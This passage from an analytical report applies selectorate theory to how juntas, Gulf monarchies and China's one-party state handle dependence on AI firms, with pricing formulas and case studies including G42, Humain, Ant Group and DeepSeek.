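The ruler saves money if the army owns the system or if she can choose between two suppliers. A sole supplier would get more than the five remaining officers combined and raise her bill by half.

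The officers who keep their places do slightly better than before, but no officer knows in advance whether he will be one of them. If he thinks he has an even chance of staying, bringing in the firm cuts his expected reward from 18.2 to 10.8. He gains on average only if he is at least 85 percent sure of staying. If a thousand people were eligible for the coalition instead of twenty, 60 percent would be enough, because he would have less to lose and more to gain. Officers in a junta should therefore resist replacement harder than members of an equally small coalition with a large selectorate.

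Officers would probably object less to a system that the army owns. An officer would need to be only about 70 percent sure of his place to accept it, because no outsider takes a share.

### Keeping the firm out, or taking it over

*Military Rule* (Geddes, Frantz and Wright, 2014) distinguishes military regimes, where other senior officers can restrain the leader, from rule by a strongman who no longer has to consult them. Selectorate theory's juntas are closer to military regimes, such as Brazil's dictatorship of 1964 to 1985, than to strongman rule, such as Idi Amin's in Uganda.

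The leader of a new military government is vulnerable because any officer with a few hundred troops could remove him. He can reassure the other officers by retiring from active duty, so that he no longer controls their careers, and by letting them run the ministries and security services.

Officers also want the army to be the only armed force. They have resented party militias and presidential guards, and researchers have listed among the reasons for coups the creation of workers' militias and even the guards' nicer uniforms. Armed drones run by a company outside the chain of command would be another rival force. Officers would probably try to block them, and would have the means while they still had their troops.

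They might welcome AI for other work, such as identifying protest organisers early. Regular officers often dislike repressing civilians and worry that their soldiers will refuse to shoot. Identifying organisers early could save officers from having to give the order to shoot.

After Chile's 1973 coup, some regional commanders killed suspected leftists, while others treated political prisoners humanely. The disagreement threatened the army's unity, so the junta gave the work of repression to a new, centralised security service. General Augusto Pinochet then used that service to watch the army. If officers accepted an AI system for monitoring protesters, it could likewise be used to read the officers' own messages.

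The army could instead buy the computers, obtain a copy of the model and run the system itself. It would have no supplier to pay for loyalty, although its copy would gradually fall behind newer models. But someone would have to command the system, and if one officer had sole control, his price would rise from 25.8 to 200 (last row of the table) because every possible ruler would need him. The other officers could reduce this danger by rotating the command or by requiring two officers to approve any important order.

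### Using the firm against other officers

A leader who wants to become a strongman has a different use for AI. According to Geddes and colleagues, such leaders often build up civilian support so that they depend less on the army, and then play the factions off against each other. About 60 percent of dictators who seized power by force later created a party or allied themselves with an existing one. Regimes whose military leaders created a party lasted three times as long on average as those without one. (Some of that difference may exist because secure leaders find it easier to build parties.)

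A party can make a junta leader less dependent on his officers, but he has to reward its thousands of members. An AI firm might give him some of the same independence while adding only one supporter to his coalition, particularly if he could use its systems to detect which colonels were talking to each other. He would do best to bring the firm in early, while the officers were divided and before they understood what it could do.

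Taking sides in a divided junta would be risky for the firm too. In the formula, every new ruler keeps a sole supplier. But an officer whom the firm's systems had spied on might refuse to trust them after he took power, even if he had nothing as good. The firm could then lose the secure position that lets it charge a high price. Selling to the army as a whole would be safer, and the officers would prefer that too.

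If senior officers in a working junta made no attempt to stop an outside sole supplier from taking over armed units, and lost their posts as a result, that would count against the prediction.

### How long juntas last

Force is less useful for staying in power than one might expect. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Leaders of military regimes had a 16 to 20 percent chance of being removed each year, depending on the source of the data, and other officers carried out most of the removals. The regimes had about a 13 percent chance of ending each year. If that chance stayed constant, half of all military regimes would have ended after five years and three quarters after ten.

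Magaloni found the same half-life in data for 1950 to 2000, but fewer than a tenth of the regimes lasted ten years. Definitions may partly explain the gap, since Magaloni counts a dictatorship as military only while an active member of the armed forces heads it.

These figures fit the idea that supporters in a junta risk little by defecting. They also suggest that an AI firm that signs a ten-year contract with a junta should expect to deal with more than one leader. A firm that the next leader could replace would have good reason to ask for early payment.

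The way juntas end fits the theory less well. Force brought down only about 43 percent of military regimes, compared with 64 percent of dominant-party regimes and more than 90 percent of personal dictatorships. Nearly 62 percent of military regimes gave way to democracy. In the selectorate model, no member of a small coalition would choose to give up his private goods by leaving power. Officers often do, usually by holding an election among civilians. Geddes and colleagues explain that when factions start to split the army, many officers care more about preserving its unity than about staying in government.

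Officers can risk leaving office because they still have the army afterward. An officer whose troops had been replaced by machines would have no army to go back to, or at least much less power in it. AI could therefore make juntas less likely to form but harder to end.

None of these data go beyond 2010, so they can't include a junta that depended on an AI firm. The military-led governments of Myanmar and the Sahel would be a more direct test, but using them would require finding out who supplies their AI, which officers control it and who can switch it off. This report does not examine those suppliers, so its account of AI in juntas is a prediction that has not been tested against a current case.

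### Why monarchies last longer

Selectorate theory puts juntas and monarchies in the same category because both have a small winning coalition (W) and a small selectorate (S), but monarchies last much longer. The yearly chance of removal was about 5 percent for an individual monarch and 2 percent for the monarchy itself. At 2 percent a year, four out of five monarchies would survive ten years, compared with one in four military regimes. The sizes of W and S can't explain a difference this large.

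Magaloni attributes the difference to succession. Members of a royal family can expect to benefit from the monarchy for life, and one of them will inherit it, so they have less reason to risk a rebellion now. Officers in a junta have no assurance that they will benefit from the next one.

The fates of deposed rulers also support this. Geddes and colleagues found that when a ruling family replaces a monarch, it seldom arrests or kills him, but that if the monarchy falls, he faces a strong chance of exile, prison or death. Living monarchs are rarely removed, so this evidence is tentative. Still, a prince who wants a different king usually has strong reasons to keep the throne in the family.

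Other explanations are possible. Many of the least durable monarchies fell in the first decades after the Second World War, and several of the survivors have exported a lot of oil. Still, the figures suggest that a supporter's identity and expected inheritance matter, as well as the number of people who could replace him. A royal relative might therefore be a safer person to put in charge of AI than the same formula implies.

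### When the family controls the firm

If the ruling family controls an AI firm, the firm can add to the ruler's budget without adding an outsider to her coalition. For the monarch with ten supporters from a pool of twenty, a family firm that earns the treasury an extra 500 a year would raise her budget from 1,000 to 1,500. Each supporter's share would rise from 18.2 to 27.3, and she would keep 1,227 instead of 818. An outside owner would have kept the 500 and, as a sole supplier, could have asked for more.

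The ruling family of Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, controls much of the emirate's AI industry. Its main AI companies are G42, which develops AI and builds data centres, and MGX, a state-backed investment firm that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed has chaired both. He is also the national security adviser and a brother of the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, so he was an important member of the ruling coalition before either company existed.

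Neither company relies only on the family's money. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board. MGX raised $49 billion for its first fund, which attracted interest from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). These investors have a claim on the profits, but they don't pass the test for membership in the coalition, because a pension fund that sold its share would not help a challenger in Abu Dhabi.

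MGX has also bought into several of the companies on which Abu Dhabi might otherwise depend. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX's fund was already investing in OpenAI and xAI in June 2026. By November it had gained about $20 billion from Anthropic's stock market debut, and *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) describes MGX's bets on rival developers. Abu Dhabi gets some of the profit whichever of them does best. But a minority shareholder can't make a company keep serving a particular government, so these stakes protect the emirate's income better than its access to AI.

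Family control keeps the firm's power inside the family, but one relative may end up with most of it, a risk the example leaves out. If every possible ruler needed the systems that a brother controlled, that brother would be as hard to drop as an outside supplier, and unlike a company, he could take the throne. In 1966 Abu Dhabi's ruling family deposed its ruler, Sheikh Shakhbut, in favour of his brother Zayed, the father of both Mohamed and Tahnoon. There is no sign that Tahnoon plans to take the throne, and a brother who already has a large share of the state's business has a lot to lose by trying.

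Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the government for his father, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 and became its chairman. Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund that he also chairs, so no other prince gains a power base from it. This is consistent with the events of 2017, when the crown prince replaced his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef as heir and the king dismissed another cousin, Mutaib bin Abdullah, as head of the National Guard.

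The two arrangements keep outsiders from controlling the firm in different ways. Having a trusted brother run it lets the ruler share the work, while running it himself leaves him one less relative to worry about. Neither proves that fear of outsiders was the motive, because Gulf rulers put relatives and state funds in charge of most important industries. The prediction would be less plausible if a secure monarch let an independent local businessman control the only systems her police and guards could use, even though her family could have owned equally good ones.

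### Chips that need Washington's permission

G42 and Humain are not dominant AI firms as this report defines them, because both depend on foreign technology. Humain's partners include the American companies Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and xAI. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and G42 each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. A ruler can fully own a company like this and still depend on a foreign government for the chips in its data centres.

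The UAE's access has improved a great deal since then. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, moved the country into its most favoured group. It cited the UAE's support for American security interests and its promises to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 can now import advanced AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment, as can American companies operating in the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI (listed in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*).

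This is less freedom than it sounds. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* that the rule widens the exceptions to licensing but keeps the licences, and that the bureau must approve each recipient by name. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that every end user needs approval too. The US government can presumably withdraw these approvals.

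The bureau made MGX a weaker promise, to "favorably review" applications involving it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. The article does not establish that the payment affected the rule.

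Four months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that countries which tolerate evasion could lose their favoured status. A Gulf company that wants American chips therefore has to consider the American government's wishes when it chooses its customers.

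The November rule also restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including group D:4, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The UAE had left D:4 in July. Saudi Arabia was in it when the US first restricted sales of such chips to the region in 2023. If Saudi Arabia is still in D:4, Humain needs permission for purchases that G42 can make without it.

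### When another state is indispensable

A ruler who relies on a foreign AI firm also needs the support of the firm's home government, because the firm can't always decide for itself whether to stay. The US government could order an American firm to leave even if the firm were satisfied with what the monarch paid. Paying the firm more would not win the government's support.

The home government resembles a sole supplier in the formula. Any prince who took power would need chips as much as the present ruler does, so Washington has little to lose from a change of ruler if it finds the new one acceptable. Washington's demands are also harder to express as a share of the budget. It can ask the ruler to keep out Chinese equipment, guard its data centres or invest in the United States, and a new US president may ask for something else.

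How quickly a cut-off would hurt depends on what the foreign supplier provides. The supplier could shut off access to a model running on computers in Virginia within minutes. Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working, but no new ones would arrive. If comparable countries doubled their computing power every year, the cut-off country would have a quarter as much as they did after two years. Falling behind like this would be serious for an industry, but it would happen far too slowly to decide a palace coup.

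Rulers can reduce some of this dependence. In July 2026 G42 joined an alliance for open AI models started by Nvidia, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called "frontier open models" essential (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. It still needs chips to run the model, and Nvidia's are American. Chinese chips would be an alternative, but a country that buys them could lose access to the better American ones.

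The ruler can replace a general or a prince in his post, but he can't dismiss the American government or appoint a different one. He can promote a colonel in the general's place, and if the troops accept the colonel, the general has nothing left to bargain with. He can give a prince's ministry to a brother, although the prince keeps his royal birth. But a general can surround the palace at short notice, and a prince can claim the throne. The American government can do neither by withholding chips, and it would have to weigh the quarrel against its military bases, arms sales and interest in oil.

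These other ties also make it hard to say how much AI adds. The United States mattered to the Gulf monarchies long before they wanted its chips, and losing American protection might be a more urgent problem for a ruler than losing access to new chips.

Foreign approval has decided successions in the region before. Britain was responsible for Abu Dhabi's defence and foreign relations in 1966, and the ruling family had British support when it replaced Shakhbut with Zayed. Four years later, British officers helped Qaboos bin Said overthrow his father in Oman. Both princes needed to know that Britain would not stand in their way, but they did not have to offer it a place at court. A prince with similar ambitions today would need the same assurance from Washington, and the supply of chips would give him another reason to seek it.

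## Single-party regimes

The leader of a single-party regime depends on a small coalition, as the head of a junta does, but she can replace its members from a far larger pool. The resulting loyalty norm lets her keep ordinary supporters with small rewards, but it does not reduce what she must give a firm that every possible leader needs. Becoming indispensable should therefore increase a supporter's rewards more in a single-party regime than in any other kind.

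In the earlier pricing formula, becoming a sole supplier raises a supporter's retention chance from W/S to 1, which multiplies his price by

(1 − δW/S) / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.9 and ten supporters, this comes to 9.9 in the single-party regime, where 1,000 people are eligible, and 5.5 in the junta, where only twenty are. The price rises to 100 in both, from 10.1 in the single-party regime and 18.2 in the junta.

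The difference looks smaller in the leader's total bill. Turning one ordinary supporter into a sole supplier costs the party leader an extra 90 a round and the junta leader an extra 82. The two leaders differ more in how many suppliers they want. A second equal supplier cuts the firm's price to 18.2 in both regimes. The junta leader pays any officer that much, but it is nearly twice what the party leader pays an ordinary supporter, so she still gains from adding a third supplier or even a tenth.

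The leader of a single-party regime should therefore keep several AI suppliers in business, even if some are inferior, and should act against a firm before it becomes hard to replace. China is the obvious place to test this because one party governs it and many of the world's leading AI developers are there.

### Ant Group

Before AI firms became prominent, the Chinese government quarreled with Ant Group, a financial company. Ant ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans through it. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in what would have been the largest share sale in history. At about $310 billion, Ant would have been worth more than any of the four big state banks (McGregor 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*).

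On 24 October Ant's co-founder, Jack Ma, criticised the "outdated supervision" of finance in a speech to bankers and regulators (described in Elegant and Chandler's *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*, 2020). Nine days later the central bank and three other regulators summoned him. They warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks, Fortune (2020) reported. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the meeting and the changing rules as reasons Ant might no longer qualify. President Xi Jinping made the decision himself, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by NDTV.

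The government then acted against other platform companies. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma also co-founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants sell only on its site. They removed the ride-hailing app Didi from app stores days after the company listed in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, after the campaign had ended. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the campaign from 2020 to late 2022 and says the government then loosened its policies to help the economy grow.

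Xi could have managed without Ant, and so could any other leader, because Tencent's WeChat Pay offered much the same service. Xi also had no visible challenger, and under the formula a leader need offer nothing to a firm that no challenger is trying to recruit. If Xi was managing his coalition, he was guarding against some future rival.

The evidence for this is one *Wall Street Journal* report from February 2021, which relied on unnamed sources. According to the report, an official investigation had found that some investors in Ant had ties to political families that might challenge Xi. One of them was Boyu Capital, an investment firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. The listing would have made these investors much richer. On this account, the danger came more from the people who would profit from Ant than from anything Ant did for the state.

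### Other reasons for the crackdown

Financial risk explains the Ant decision at least as well. Banks and other investors supplied about 98 percent of the money for the loans that Ant arranged. On the day they met Ma, the regulators published draft rules that would have required online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant's share of a 1,000 yuan loan would have risen from about 20 yuan to at least 300. People who bought shares that week would have paid for a business that was about to become much less profitable.

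Emerald's *Halted China IPO sends political and policy signals* (2020) concludes that the episode sped up publication of the lending rules. So the government probably had its own reasons for the rules, and Ma's speech may have affected their timing.

Competition policy could explain the Alibaba fine, since forcing merchants to sell on only one site would break the law in many countries. Data security could explain the action against Didi, which held detailed records of where people travelled and had just listed in the United States. Ideology, or at least social policy, could explain the ban on tutoring, since the government blamed tutoring for burdening children and their parents. It is hard to see how tutoring companies could have helped anyone overthrow Xi, so coalition management does not explain the ban.

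The end of the campaign is inconclusive evidence. The government might have relaxed because growth was slowing, or because the companies no longer worried it.

### What the state owns

The Chinese government now has several ways to influence AI firms without taking them over. One is a *special management share*, or golden share, a small stake that gives the state more say than its size would suggest. These shares became an important tool as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance grew (Sayari, 2026). The internet regulator, for example, took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* reports that such a stake, in theory, lets officials nominate directors or influence important decisions.

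The state's holdings in the newer AI developers vary widely. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) used company filings to trace who owns five independent developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. It found that eighteen government bodies together hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company. None appears on the company's list of shareholders, because they all invested through funds or partnerships. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4 percent, and the city of Yangzhou holds 1 percent. Such investors probably want a good return, and eighteen of them would find it difficult to direct the company together.

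DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held 81.6 percent of its Chinese company in August 2026. A national AI fund held 0.28 percent, but after a funding round in June it was the only outside investor with a vote. The fund could never outvote Liang, though it may hear about decisions early. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the June round himself, which helped him keep control.

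A second funding round that autumn valued DeepSeek at about $91.7 billion. The investors included two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). China Mobile supplied 7.7 percent of the money for a partnership that owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so it indirectly owns about 1.3 percent of the company. Boyu Capital also invested, so even if its stake in Ant alarmed Xi in 2020, he was apparently not worried enough to keep it out of DeepSeek.

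The Communist Party also has committees inside companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more members work. The committees' influence varies a lot between private firms, so having one is weak evidence of who makes a firm's decisions.

The power to cut off an AI developer's access to computing may give the government more influence than a seat on the developer's board. Nye and Sun (2026) argue in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that Chinese firms now fit their plans to the state's goals before anyone tells them to, because the state controls computing infrastructure they need.

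### Keeping engineers and assets at home

An AI firm has some protection from a ruler if its engineers can leave and part of its property is abroad. The Chinese government has been reducing both protections.

By May 2026, Chinese officials were requiring some AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before travelling abroad. They selected people by importance to the country rather than rank, according to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026). The government had earlier stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving China while it investigated the company's $2 billion sale to Meta. It then demanded that Meta undo the purchase.

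In September, new rules allowed exit bans on people who break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Later that month, some executives learned that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. The measures are not a general travel ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover, according to 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

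Developers are also moving their legal structures back to China. In many Chinese start-ups, foreign investors hold their shares through a holding company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands. StepFun dismantled this arrangement in April 2026 under regulatory pressure, and Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same. Of the two publicly listed developers in WireScreen's study, Zhipu is incorporated in China, but MiniMax still has a parent company abroad.

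Together these measures make it easier for the government to take over a firm and keep it running. But the simplest explanation for the travel limits is fear that technology will leak to the United States. China has long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, who were not rivals for power. The limits may backfire, because an ambitious engineer who expects to lose the right to travel has a reason to leave early.

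### Ten developers instead of one

The prediction fits the evidence best on the number of suppliers. Besides the five independent developers, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent have advanced models of their own. With ten equal suppliers, the formula puts the price of one at 11.0, only slightly more than the 10.1 for an ordinary supporter. These ten are not equal, but none is far ahead of all the others. Even in consumer chatbots, where ByteDance led in early 2026 with about 163 million monthly users, Alibaba had more than 100 million (Asia Society).

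The security services also buy from many firms. Beraja and colleagues' data for *AI-tocracy* include more than a thousand companies that won facial-recognition contracts. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) reports that the party has encouraged a market in AI censorship tools, which makes it cheaper for companies to obey censorship rules.

The government did not create all this competition, however. None of the five independent developers began as a state company, and much of their money came from larger technology firms. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three. City governments have their own reasons to support local developers, such as jobs and prestige, which may have motivated Shanghai's state investors to back StepFun. The same ten suppliers might have emerged even if the leader had cared nothing about managing a coalition.

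Tencent's investments also make the ten less independent than they look. The formula assumes that suppliers don't collude, and that assumption is less likely to hold if one company has a stake in several of them. Tencent's stake in DeepSeek reportedly carries no votes, so for now this is a small concern.

Chinese developers have also released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls this a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Within China, however, the releases make ministries less dependent on the developers, because a ministry can run its own copy of a model.

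A chip maker might be harder to replace than any of these developers. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy, and a researcher quoted by China Daily says DeepSeek has moved its models onto Huawei's Ascend chips. If most developers did the same, the government could choose among ten models but would need Huawei to run them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these measures have more than one plausible motive, but the motives lead to different predictions about which firms the government will control most tightly and what would persuade it to stop.

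| Motive | Who should face the tightest controls | What should let the government relax |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition management | Firms without an equal, or whose owners could help a rival leader | A usable replacement, or a trusted person in charge |
| Financial risk | Firms whose failure would hurt lenders | More capital |
| Competition policy | Firms that shut out competitors | Fair access for competitors |
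| Data security | Firms whose data could reach foreigners | Secure storage and fewer foreign connections |
| Ideology | Firms whose products spread forbidden ideas | Obedience to content rules |
| Technology leaks | People who know things foreign rivals want | Loss of interest abroad |

A recent investigation shows how hard these tests can be to apply. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the internet regulator was examining whether data from DeepSeek and Moonshot had reached Anthropic. The subject of the inquiry suggests a concern with data security. But Alibaba used Anthropic's models on a larger scale, and the inquiry did not focus on Alibaba. This weakens the data-security explanation unless Alibaba sent less sensitive material. It also gives little support to the coalition-management explanation, since Alibaba is the bigger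 and better connected company.

Ideology and coalition management are also easy to confuse. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, reportedly warned that AI could be an immediate danger to the party's hold on power (The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026)). He may have meant that chatbots might spread dissent, a danger from people outside the coalition that stricter content rules would address. Those rules would do nothing if he meant that a company might help one leader against another.

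The best test would be a case where the other motives don't apply. Suppose one company makes the best system for coordinating the police, keeps all its data in China, has no debts and obeys every content rule. If the government still pays for a worse system from a second company and trains officers to use both, coalition management becomes a much more likely motive. The government might also just want a backup in case of breakdowns, so it would help to know whether it also kept the two companies' owners and political patrons apart.

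### What the party changes

A ruling party can make a firm less dangerous by choosing who runs it. In August 2015 the Chinese Communist Party swapped the heads of China Telecom and China Unicom, two competing state companies. Either man was easy to replace, even though the country depended on their companies' networks. Because the party has more than 100 million members to choose from, a manager it appoints should need about the same reward for his loyalty as any other supporter, even if his company is indispensable.

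Control through party appointments works less well for a firm like DeepSeek, whose founder owns most of it and may be hard to replace as a researcher. It also works only while people obey the appointments, because a manager who is about to be dismissed can still switch off the system before he leaves.

The party can also make supporters more patient. Magaloni's explanation for the long life of monarchies applies here too, because an official who expects promotion under the next leader has less reason to back a rebellion now. But this patience depends on a predictable succession. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader without an obvious successor.

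It is much harder to say who belongs to the coalition. On paper, the party's Central Committee elects the leader. It has 205 full members, so W would be 103. If those 205 members are also the selectorate, W/S is about one half, and becoming indispensable raises a supporter's price by a factor of 5.5, as in a junta. If the selectorate is the whole party, W/S is close to zero and the factor is almost ten. The claim that indispensability matters most in single-party regimes therefore depends on a choice about S that nobody can check, which is a version of Gallagher and Hanson's objection.

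It is also unclear whether the Central Committee decides who leads. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, Hua Guofeng and a few allies arrested four members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. One of the allies commanded the leaders' guards. The rest of the Politburo approved the arrests afterwards. A firm that ran the guards' communications would have had more influence on the outcome than most members of the Central Committee.

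Vietnam's Communist Party also governs alone, but it has put important technology companies under its security ministries. The defence ministry owns Viettel, the country's largest telecoms company, which also develops AI. In 2025 the government gave another operator, MobiFone, to the ministry of public security. A leader with two such suppliers does not depend on a private owner or on a single ministry. However, MobiFone needed a new owner anyway, because the government was abolishing the committee that held it. The arrangement could also strengthen whoever runs either ministry. To Lam was minister of public security for eight years before he became party leader in 2024, after corruption investigations removed several of his colleagues.

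### How the prediction could fail

One developer could pull far ahead of the rest, though DeepSeek's high valuation doesn't prove that it will. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes access to chips as the Chinese industry's main concern. If chips stay scarce, the government may have to choose whether to concentrate them in one company. Dividing a limited supply among ten developers keeps each of them replaceable, but it may leave all of them behind the Americans. Giving most of the chips to one private company and leaving its founder in control would count heavily against the prediction. The outcome would still be consistent with the prediction if the government made that company share its models or put a party official in charge.

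The security services could also come to depend on one supplier without anybody intending it. An agency that had spent years adapting its work to one firm's systems might protect the firm from the leader to avoid starting again. She would then face the firm and the agency together. The House committee devotes an annex of its report to Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force of the Chinese military, but such a connection is far from dependence, which would be better judged by how long the force would need to replace Zhipu's systems.

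A succession struggle would be the most severe test of a policy of keeping firms replaceable. With ten suppliers, prices stay low because each supplier fears losing years of future business. That fear weakens when nobody knows who will be in charge next month. With ten equal suppliers and a challenger offering 100, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises a firm's price from 11 to 53. Several contenders bidding at once might offer more than 100. The policy could therefore work while the leader was secure but fail when she or her chosen successor needed it.
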